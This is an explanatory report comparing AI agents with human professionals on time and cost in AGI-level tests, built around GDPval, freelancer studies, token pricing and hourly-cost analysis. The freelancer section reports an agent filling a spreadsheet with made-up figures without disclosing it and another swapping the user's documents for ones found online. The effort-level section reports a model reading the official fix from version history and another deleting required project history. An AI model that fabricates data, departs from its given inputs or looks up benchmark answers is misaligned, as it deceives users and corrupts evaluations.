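# Cost and Time Parity Between AI Agents and Human Workers in Tests of AI Levels

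## What level tests are and what parity means

AI companies and academic researchers publish scales that sort AI systems into levels, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by how much of the driving the car does. Some scales grade capability, or how well a system performs compared with people. Others grade autonomy, or how much a system does without a person's involvement. To find out whether a system has reached a level, evaluators often give it professional work and compare the results with a person's. The system may match the quality of the person's work but take longer, or cost more once the costs of computing, checking and mistakes are included.

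### Agents and levels

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment as well as producing text. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the examples of fetching information from a website and clicking a button on a user's behalf. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, which interprets the situation and proposes what to do next, and a harness, the surrounding software that assembles the model's input, carries out the proposed actions and handles memory and errors. The quality and cost of the work depend on both parts. Xu and colleagues cite research in which the same model succeeded about equally often under different harnesses, but at very different cost.

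A published level is a step on a scale, with a written description of what a system must do to reach it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out a widely cited capability scale with five levels of performance. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Superhuman" system, at the top level, outperforms everyone. The scale grades breadth separately, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow.

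Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest. They treat autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must ask permission before every action has low autonomy. It also takes up a person's time by design, so its autonomy level affects the cost of the work even if its capability stays the same.

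### From a level to a test

Evaluators use a level test to decide whether a system has reached a stated level. To build one, they have to choose the tasks, the people to compare against, and a pass mark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a procedure of this kind. Evaluators run the system on a broad set of tasks, collect results from people on the same tasks under the same conditions, and then calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms.

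Burnell and colleagues argue that the tasks should be private because a system's results reveal little about its ability if the answers were in its training data. Morris and colleagues call for a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks, arguing that nobody can list everything a general system should be able to do. They do not propose a task set themselves.

The human baseline is the person, hours and wage that evaluators compare the agent against. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would exclude people not fluent in English. The choice of baseline can decide the result, since a system may draft a contract better than the median school-leaver but worse than a lawyer. It also affects cost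 comparisons, because a lawyer both sets a higher standard and charges more per hour. Evaluators' baselines are often poor. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a review that found small or convenience samples, people and models tested on different items, and results reported without uncertainty.

A pass mark sets how well a system must do on each task and on how many tasks it must do that well. Morris and colleagues set the first with percentiles but don't set the second. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people also do better at some tasks than others. Chance complicates any pass mark because a system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, as Burnell and colleagues point out. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next one will succeed.

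### Task-share tests

Many claims about AI and employment rely on the task-share test, a type of level test that measures what share of paid work an agent can do. Proposed pass marks vary widely. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, would set the mark for "transformative AI" at 50% of jobs weighted by money, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a threshold common in forecasting work, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

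The best-known data set for such tests is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company OpenAI. A popular claim about speed and cost is also based on its figures. It contains 1,320 tasks collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of those tasks, other professionals compared unlabelled work by people and by models. The win rate is the share of tasks on which graders judge the agent's work as good as or better than the expert's. Some calculations count only "better", which gives a lower figure.

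A 50% win rate on GDPval does not mean that an agent can do half of all paid work, because GDPval leaves out manual labour and tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Test sets in general lean towards what developers find interesting. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto 1,016 US occupations and reports a strong tilt towards programming and away from the categories with most of the employment and economic value.

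How tasks are weighted also matters. If a job consists of six one-hour tasks and four six-hour tasks, an agent that can do only the short ones does 60% of the tasks but 20% of the hours. This example is realistic, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates fell as tasks got longer.

### Quality, time and cost parity

An agent has quality parity when graders judge its finished work to be as good as a qualified person's. It has time parity when its whole workflow, from request to accepted result, takes no longer than a person's. It has cost parity when that workflow, including expected losses, costs no more than a person's. Both time and cost include every human step in the agent's workflow. An agent can reach any one of these kinds of parity without reaching the other two.

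An insurer needs a report that reconciles a year of claims from one clinic. An analyst earning $50 an hour takes eight hours to write it, at a cost of $400. The insurer tries three agents.

The "checked" agent writes reports as good as the analyst's in three hours for $70. The insurer cannot tell in advance whether a report is sound, so it pays a specialist $60 an hour to trace every figure to its source, which takes six hours. The "unchecked" agent finishes in 20 minutes for $10, and nobody checks its reports. One report in twenty contains an error that costs $10,000 to fix, an average loss of $500 per report, and graders prefer the analyst's work. The "overnight" agent runs for 12 hours in a discounted queue for $5, after which a clerk paid $20 an hour spends an hour tidying the report. Its figures are correct, but it omits explanations the analyst would give, and graders again prefer the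 analyst's work.

| | Total time | Total cost | Quality parity | Time parity | Cost parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 8 hours | $400 | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Checked agent | 9 hours | $430 | yes | no | no |
| Unchecked agent | 20 minutes | $510 | no | yes | no |
| Overnight agent | 13 hours | $25 | no | no | yes |

In real systems too, quality scores alone are a poor guide to how much human time an agent needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audit cases, in which the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To raise the combined accuracy of agent and clinicians to a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of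 Sonnet 5's, so GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review despite nearly equal accuracy. The experiment covers one workflow and one way of passing cases to clinicians, so the size of the gap may differ in other work.

### Tokens and usage pricing

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Companies that sell access to a model usually charge one price per million input tokens and a higher price per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, has a list price of $2 for input and $10 for output, according to *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). At those prices, a run with 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $4.50.

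Most of that sum pays for input, as is typical of agents, because the harness sends the accumulated history back to the model at each step. Liu and Li (2026) note in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that the final answer makes up only a small fraction of the tokens in coding agents. Many providers charge less for cached input, meaning text that the model has recently processed. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), an agent that matched classical texts to their translations used 75 million input tokens, 85% of them cached. At list prices its usage cost $2.03, compared with about $8.30 without caching.

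### The full cost account

The token bill covers only part of what an organisation spends when it gives work to an agent. A full account has six entries.

- Run cost is what one attempt costs in model usage, tools and computing, before any human time.
- Retries are further attempts at the same task. Some developers run several attempts on purpose and keep the best. By the accounting in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), this costs the price of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts, plus the cost of picking the winner.
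- Review cost is the value of the human time that goes into deciding whether the output is usable. It need not fall when tokens get cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model in which scarce expertise and slow feedback push the cost of verification up while the cost of automation falls.
- Redo cost is the value of the human time that goes into repairing or replacing output that failed review.
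- Undetected failures are serious errors that pass review and come to light, if at all, after somebody has used the work. Their cost bears no relation to the token bill. Liu and Li give the example of deleting data, which takes few tokens and can do irreversible harm.
- Set-up covers connecting the agent to an organisation's systems and maintaining it afterwards, which Xu and colleagues list among the costs that determine the real return. Volume matters a great deal here: a set-up cost of $20,000 adds $200 to each task if the agent does 100 tasks, and $2 if it does 10,000.

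Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put several of these entries into a formula. When a worker hands a task to an AI system, checks the result and redoes the task after finding an error, the expected cost is:

run cost + checking cost + (chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking catches the error × cost of doing the task by hand)

Their model then deducts a separate loss for every wrong result that remains, including tasks the worker redid badly. It also assumes that each additional unit of checking costs more than the last and catches fewer new errors. If so, an organisation that tries to remove every undetected failure will eventually spend more on review than it saves in losses.

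The human side of the comparison also includes mistakes, review by supervisors, and the work of redoing what was wrong. Huang and colleagues account for this by giving the worker a success rate below 100%; their example uses 75% for the worker and 65% for the AI. Analysts can also choose how to price an hour of work. An hourly wage leaves out benefits and overheads, whereas *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses a "fully loaded" salary for developers, which normally includes them.

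Including these entries can change the verdict even if the agent stays the same. The $400 for the insurer's analyst covered only the analyst's hours. If a supervisor on $80 an hour also spends an hour reading the report, the human baseline becomes nine hours and $480. The checked agent, at nine hours and $430, then has parity on all three measures. If one analyst report in a hundred also contains the $10,000 error, the baseline rises by $100 to $580. The unchecked agent then has cost parity at $510, although its reports are still worse.

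A claim that an agent works faster or more cheaply than a person therefore means little until we know which times and costs were counted for each. What do the published comparisons count? And should a level require an agent to match people on total time and cost, as well as on quality? Morris and colleagues would let a system qualify by showing that it can do the tasks, even if no one deploys it, while some economic definitions of AGI require it to do the work more cheaply than people.

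## Where the "100 times faster and cheaper" figure comes from

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, which announced GDPval on 25 September 2025. OpenAI wrote that frontier models, the most capable then available, could complete GDPval tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". In the next sentence, it said these figures cover only inference time (the time a model spends producing its output) and API billing (what developers pay to call the model from other software). They leave out human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of fitting the output into a real workplace. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* reported this caveat directly below the claim.

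### How GDPval compares models with professionals

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages, counting only occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital. This gave them 44 occupations, including software developers, lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

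Professionals in those occupations wrote the 1,320 tasks from their own work experience. Each had at least four years in the occupation, with an average of 14. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. In one, a manufacturing engineer designs a fixture that lets one worker instead of two test a cable-reeling truck, and presents the concept as a PDF. In another, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii turns notes and screenshots into a written procedure for handling reservations. Reviewers checked each task five times on average.

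The speed and cost figures come from the open subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Each model attempted every task three times, and three professionals from the relevant occupation graded each attempt blind. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Two people who graded the same attempt agreed 71% of the time on average.

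Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to professional quality, with the highest win rate at 47.6%. The researchers could not obtain cost estimates for Claude, Gemini or Grok, so all the speed and cost figures, including the "100 times" claim, describe only OpenAI's models.

### The naive ratio

Patwardhan and colleagues call the calculation behind the claim the "naive ratio":

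time ratio = average human time ÷ average model time

cost ratio = average human cost ÷ average model cost

The comparison uses human averages of 404 minutes and $361 per task. The model figures are averages of the response times and billed amounts recorded over three API runs of each task. Dividing the human averages by the published ratios gives each model's approximate time and run cost.

| Model | Win rate | Time ratio | Implied time per task | Cost ratio | Implied run cost |
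|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 1.2 minutes | 5,172 | $0.07 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 2.2 minutes | 1,265 | $0.29 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 2.5 minutes | 480 | $0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 4.5 minutes | 474 | $0.76 |

The announcement's "100x" for speed is close to GPT-5's ratio of 90, but its "100x" for cost is far below the paper's lowest cost ratio, 474. OpenAI does not explain the difference. It may have wanted one round number for both. If so, the popular claim understates the cost ratio almost fivefold by the paper's method.

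A larger problem is that the naive ratio doesn't account for quality. GPT-4o has by far the highest ratios in the table and the lowest win rate, and a program that returned a blank page within a second would score higher than all four models. The ratio also counts every output as finished work, including the roughly 61% of GPT-5's outputs that graders judged worse than the professional's. When Patwardhan and colleagues include the time and cost of reviewing and redoing work, GPT-5's advantage falls below twofold in both speed and cost.

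The figure also excludes the time someone spends writing the request. GDPval requests are unusually complete, and graders rated 89% of them as well specified. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find data in the reference files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests. An organisation therefore has to pay somebody to write equally complete instructions or accept a lower win rate. A human professional needs instructions as well, but can usually ask questions or draw on knowledge of the client.

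### GPT-5.2 and later models

OpenAI repeated the comparison when it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with a much lower figure for speed. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the model produced its GDPval outputs at more than 11 times the speed of professionals and less than 1% of the cost. Its win rate was 70.9%, up from 38.8% for GPT-5.

Ties account for more than half of that improvement. Graders judged GPT-5.2's work strictly better than the professional's in 49.8% of comparisons, against 35.5% for GPT-5, while the share of ties rose from about 3% to 21%. A tie is enough for quality parity, but the 70.9% figure is much higher than the share of tasks on which the model beat the expert. The 39.0% win rate for GPT-5 in the naive-ratio table probably includes ties too. Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as the share of outputs that graders rated "better", but their figure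 almost matches OpenAI's later one for wins and ties together.

OpenAI gives less detail about GPT-5.2's speed and cost than about GPT-5's. It says the figures are estimates based on "historical metrics" but doesn't specify the metrics or the human baseline, and it warns that speed in ChatGPT may vary. It presents the figures as a sign that the model can help with professional work under human oversight. If the baseline is still 404 minutes and $361, GPT-5.2 took up to 37 minutes and cost up to $3.61 per task.

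The human side of the ratio is a fixed number, so the ratio can fall only if the model takes longer. Models have improved partly by doing more work on each task. Developers can raise a model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text it generates to work through a problem before answering. Patwardhan and colleagues found that higher effort raised the win rate by up to 4.3 percentage points for o3 and 6.1 points for GPT-5. They also wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and check them for formatting errors before submitting them. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and the win rate rose by 5 points. In the same experiment, they had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts, which takes about four times as much computing. Each of these methods improves quality but makes the model slower or more expensive.

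OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at "heavy" effort, the highest setting in ChatGPT Pro, which fits this explanation. But the company has not broken down the causes of the fall from 90 to 11, and a change in how it measured time could account for some of it. Even after the drop, the model's running time, 37 minutes against nearly seven hours for a human, is a small part of any workflow in which a person reads the result carefully.

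OpenAI continued to report GDPval scores after GPT-5.2, but without a speed or cost multiple against professionals beside them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, from March 2026, gives a win rate of 83.0%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April, gives 84.9%. Both posts compare speed and cost with earlier models instead. GPT-5.5 generates each token about as fast as GPT-5.4 and needs fewer tokens for the same coding tasks, according to OpenAI. List prices rose over the same period:

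| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | GDPval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | 84.9% |

The cost of a run depends on both the number of tokens used and the price per token. People outside OpenAI don't have the token counts or running times for GDPval tasks, so they can't calculate a naive ratio for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The win rates also don't cleanly measure progress between models, because OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher effort setting than GPT-5.2.

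Patwardhan and colleagues, who built GDPval, have also become more careful about the claim. In their poster for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, they do not mention a hundredfold advantage and describe savings only for models combined with expert review.

### The human baseline: hours

The human times are estimates rather than measurements. The experts who wrote the tasks reported how long each would take in real work, and reviewers from the same occupation checked the estimates and corrected errors. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may be too high or too low. A person who has done a job before may forget the time spent working out how to approach it, while another may include interruptions and waiting. The model's time comes from API records.

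The paper also gives two different average times and costs for the same 220 tasks. The cost analysis uses 404 minutes (6.7 hours) and $361, while a table summarising the tasks gives 9.49 hours and $398.46. Patwardhan and colleagues left both pairs unchanged and unexplained in the version they published at ICLR 2026, though they corrected other slips, including a sentence that described Claude's 47.6% as "just over half".

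The summary table has 41% more hours than the cost analysis but only 10% more cost, so the implied pay also differs, at about $42 an hour in the table and $54 in the cost analysis. Either the extra hours fall mostly in lower-paid occupations, or Patwardhan and colleagues averaged the two sets of figures in different ways. They may also have used different people's estimates of how long the tasks take. The earlier version of the paper values each task by its "average estimated completion time", whereas the ICLR version specifies the estimate of the expert who wrote the task. Using the summary table's figures would raise GPT-5's time ratio from 90 to about 127 and its cost ratio from 474 to about 523.

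An average also hides how much the tasks vary. According to the summary table, the median task takes five hours and is worth about $175, less than half the mean value, and the longest takes 100 hours. A few very long tasks therefore account for much of the human time in the ratio. Models have their lowest win rates on long tasks, so they are least likely to do well on the tasks that raise the ratio most.

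### The human baseline: pay

Patwardhan and colleagues priced the hours at the median hourly wage for each occupation, using data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The experts averaged 14 years of experience, many had worked at well-known firms, and OpenAI required a record of promotion and management responsibility. Patwardhan and colleagues note that median wages probably understate what such people cost. The ICLR version adds that contributors earned at least $40 an hour for their work on GDPval, with higher rates for some occupations and résumés.

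GDPval therefore compares the model's quality with a senior professional's but its cost with a typical professional's. A consistent test would either use the senior professional's rate for the human cost or judge the model against work by someone on the median wage. Either change would probably favour the model.

Other omissions lower the human figure. The wages exclude overheads, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that they did not count time spent reviewing the professional's deliverable or allow for the chance that it was poor.

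The cost ratio is proportional to the assumed wage. At $100 an hour, the 404 minutes of human work would cost $673, and GPT-5's cost ratio would rise from 474 to about 884. At $40 an hour, the minimum OpenAI paid contributors, the work would cost $269 and the ratio would fall to about 354. The time ratio would stay at 90 either way.

Adding human time to the model's side has a much larger effect. If someone earning the implied wage of $54 an hour spent 15 minutes on each GPT-5 output, at a cost of about $13, the cost ratio would drop from 474 to about 25 and the time ratio from 90 to about 21. The naive ratios are so high mainly because each GPT-5 output costs only 76 cents and takes four and a half minutes, and almost any human involvement is large by comparison.

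### A comparison with recorded freelancers

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people as they worked instead of relying on self-reported hours. They hired 48 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks, logged their mouse and keyboard actions, and took screenshots. Four agents attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, administrative computation, writing and design. Most came from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm, and a program checked the results at several stages.

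Across all tasks, the agents took 88.6% less time than the freelancers. Some agents finished quickly only because they failed early, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks that both agents and humans completed successfully. The agents took 88.3% less time on those, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast, but this result may not apply to tasks that agents can't do. The paper's introduction describes agents as "88.3–96.6% faster", but the upper figure refers to the number of actions, not time.

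The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o, about 26 times cheaper, and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, about 10 times cheaper. The OpenHands averages include tasks the agent failed. Wang and colleagues did not estimate costs for ChatGPT Agent or Manus.

The agents' run costs are close to GPT-5's 76 cents on GDPval, but the ratios of human to agent cost are far smaller than GDPval's. This is mostly because the human cost of a GDPval task is about 15 times that of one of the freelancers' tasks. GDPval also estimates its human cost by multiplying estimated hours by a typical employee's wage, whereas $24.79 is a price that freelancers accepted in an open market.

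Wang and colleagues let the freelancers use any tools they liked, and 24.5% of the recorded workflows involved AI. Freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. Those who relied on it for the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug its output. Wang and colleagues suggest that less expert freelancers may also have been more likely to give AI the whole task.

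Much of the agents' speed came from writing programs for nearly everything, including design work that the freelancers did by hand in graphical software. A short script can clean a spreadsheet far faster than a person can with a mouse, but it is a poor way to judge whether a logo looks right. The agents also struggled to read scanned documents.

The agents' work was worse overall, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. Some of the failures were also hard to spot. One agent could not extract the amounts from scanned bills, so it put plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without disclosing this. Another had trouble reading the company reports the user supplied and searched for reports online instead. Agents also made calculation errors and had difficulty producing Word and PowerPoint files. The freelancers sometimes did more than the instructions required. Two-thirds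 of those who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, but none of the agents did.

The study is small, and its agents date from 2025. Win rates on GDPval more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so newer agents would probably do better on these tasks. Dividing the work between a person and an agent can also help. In one data analysis task, Manus got stuck looking for files. After a person found them, it completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a freelancer working alone.

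Even rare fabricated data affects the cost comparison, because someone has to check the spreadsheet against the original bills to find it. Wang and colleagues write that people may still need to verify agents' work. The $0.94 and $2.39 figures don't include the cost of that checking.

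## What it costs and how long it takes to run an agent

GPT-5 cost an average of 76 cents to run per GDPval task, and OpenHands an average of 94 cents per freelance task, but the cost varies a lot between runs. It depends on how many steps the agent takes, how much the model reasons, which model it is and what computers the agent uses. Two runs of the same agent on the same task often differ in cost by a factor of two.

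### One run, step by step

Researchers have studied coding agents most closely. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified test set, with four runs per model on each problem. In each round of a run, the model receives the history so far and writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to open a file or run a test. The harness adds the result to the history, so the next round starts with a longer input. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code, mostly because of this repeated input.

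As a result, the bill grows faster than the number of rounds. Suppose that each round adds 5,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500. The model reads 5,000 tokens in the first round, 10,000 in the second, and 5,000 × n(n + 1)/2 in total over n rounds. *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka* (2026), by the Czech columnist Arsen Lazarevič, gives the list prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached input tokens. The table shows what two such runs cost at these prices, assuming that each round's new tokens are billed at full price and, with caching, all older tokens at the cached price.

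| Rounds | Input tokens | Output tokens | Bill without caching | Bill with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 10,000 | $4.40 | $0.79 |
| 40 | 4.1 million | 20,000 | $16.80 | $1.98 |

Doubling the number of rounds makes an agent's run cost 3.8 times as much without caching and 2.5 times as much with it, even though the final answer, perhaps a few changed lines of code, could be the same length.

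The type of token that accounts for the largest share of the cost differs between models. In Bai and colleagues' runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input cost more in total than any other type, even at its steep discount. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download). Output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, because 96% of the input came from the cache. With that model, reducing the number of rounds saves much more than shortening the input.

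Providers bill reasoning as output, even when the user never sees it. Raising the effort setting lengthens the reasoning in each round and also adds rounds. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort settings on tasks that a model solved at every setting, so extra effort could not raise the success rate. On the SWE-Bench Pro programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at very high effort. Model calls per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and input accounted for over 40% of the cost increase. Part of the extra work was looking for the official fix, which was in the project's version history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at very high effort.

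Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. Without reasoning, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low reasoning effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

Agents also need a computer to run their tools, often a sandbox, which is an isolated machine where the agent can run commands without affecting anything else. The computer costs little for most office tasks but can be the largest expense in technical work. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents tuned the software that serves language models, and 12 two-hour runs cost about $48 in graphics-chip time and between $70 and $1,650 in model fees. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had agents attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents had four servers of Nvidia H100 chips available throughout, and experiments accounted for about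 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR says its set-up was probably inefficient.

Some harnesses add a critic, a further model call that reviews the work and sends it back with corrections. Its review adds to the cost, as do the extra rounds needed for each correction. Making four attempts at the 20-round run in the table would cost $3.16 with caching, plus the cost of choosing the best one.

Models also check their own work more at higher effort. On tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, Sun and colleagues counted 6.6 checking steps per run at the lowest setting and 12.3 at the highest. Extra checks can still miss the requirement that matters. In one case, a model that passed at lower effort checked more at maximum effort but failed because it deleted part of a project's history that the test required it to keep.

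An agent often costs less to run if it starts at low effort and reruns at high effort only after failing a check. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this policy raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using its highest setting. Sun and colleagues warn that the policy needs a reliable external check, which many organisations lack. Market reports, for example, don't come with tests as some programming tasks do.

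### Why the same task costs different amounts

A model generates text partly at random, so two runs on the same problem can diverge early. One might open the right file first, while another reads ten files and keeps them all in its history. Bai and colleagues found that, on average, the most expensive of four runs on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, and they were no more accurate than runs with moderate costs.

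Smékal measured a smaller typical spread, perhaps because the study used one model and five tasks. Repeated runs with identical instructions varied by a factor of about 1.34 around their average cost. When the average cost was higher, the runs also varied by more dollars. The wording of the task changed the average cost but not the relative spread. Cutting a full specification down to a short description of the user's problem raised the cost by 29.7% across all five tasks and by 115% on one of them.

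People are poor at predicting which tasks will be expensive for an agent. In Bai and colleagues' data, 6.7% of the problems that experts expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. The models also systematically underestimated their own token use. With one trial run costing 11 cents, Smékal predicted the cost of a new task under other instructions and effort settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial.

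The choice of model can matter more than any of this. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares models on long research and development tasks, scoring each by the best of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average inference cost of $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored nearly as high, 0.772, at $16.50.

### Elapsed time, machine time and waiting time

The time an agent takes can mean three things. Elapsed time runs from the start of the work to the result. Machine time is the total time that all the models and computers spend working. Waiting time is the part of the elapsed time when a person can do nothing else useful. If an agent makes four half-hour attempts in parallel, the machine time is two hours and the elapsed time is 30 minutes. The waiting time is 30 minutes if the user watches the screen and zero if the user is in a meeting.

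Time parity depends on elapsed time. Machine time affects cost parity through the bill, and waiting time affects it through wages. Sun and colleagues put the cost of waiting into a formula:

full cost = model bill + hourly wage × output tokens ÷ (3,600 × output tokens per second)

Sun and colleagues value time spent waiting for an agent at $33.54 an hour, the average US hourly wage. A run that produces 30,000 output tokens at 50 tokens per second takes ten minutes, so waiting for it costs $5.59. The tokens cost 60 cents at Opus 5.5's list price. In an example with GPT-5.6 Terra, waiting made up more than 80% of the full cost at every setting they compared.

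This estimate is too high for anyone who does other work during the run, as most people would if it were long. It can also be too low, because it counts only the time the model spends writing, not the time it takes to run tests or load web pages. A ten-minute run could therefore cost about 60 cents or more than $6, depending on whether the user does other work while it runs.

Running agents in parallel shortens elapsed time but not machine time, and separate agents may each have to read the same files. It works well for independent tasks, such as checking 50 contracts, and badly when each step needs the result of the last. It is also limited by how much work people can supervise and review. If ten agents each finish a report in 20 minutes, someone still has to read ten reports. The model in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* allows for agents that sit idle because developers cannot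 supervise them all, and for agents that cost a flat weekly rate even when they no longer improve the outcome.

### Ord's hourly cost

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord examined what an agent costs for each hour of human work it replaces, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Ord divided the model's cost of doing a task of that length by the length. If a model has a two-hour horizon and running it on a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

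A METR chart plots the time horizons of several models against spending per task. The line for human engineers is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Each model's curve rises, then flattens as extra spending stops helping. Ord marked two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the model's hourly cost is lowest. The saturation point is where the plateau begins, which he defines as where a 10% increase in spending extends the horizon by only 1%. He admits that this definition is somewhat arbitrary.

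At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. A human engineer cost $120 an hour at best. The models cost more per hour near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its plateau began. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a two-hour task cost about 25 times as much as a 45-minute one. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or about $525 for a task that would cost $180 with an engineer, and it fails at half of such tasks.

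Ord concluded that there was "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical use would increasingly lag behind METR's headline trend. He cautioned that o3's true cost might be several times lower than the figure shown, because METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of an older model, o1. A correction of that size would put o3 at or below the engineer's $120. Some curves also jumped at the end because the models submitted their answers only at the last moment, which makes it hard to see where the plateau starts. The chart covered few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date.

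Dividing the chart's cost figure by the horizon probably also overstates the hourly cost of a typical task near the horizon. The cost axis shows a spending limit that applies to every task, not the average amount spent. A few long, expensive successes can raise a model's horizon, and the limit has to be high enough to cover them, but a typical task may cost much less. The $350 is therefore better evidence of the cost of o3's best performance than of its ordinary work.

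Later work by METR supports the general shape of Ord's curves. In its NanoGPT experiment, METR looked for the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents, which it calls the "expenditure horizon". It estimated, mainly from interviews with two experienced contributors, that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement in training speed. It then spent more than $10,000 on agent runs. The agents' progress slowed as spending rose, and people overtook them at budgets between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant ones. The human estimate is very uncertain. However, the calculation includes computing for experiments as well as tokens, unlike Ord's hourly cost.

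### The falling price of a fixed capability

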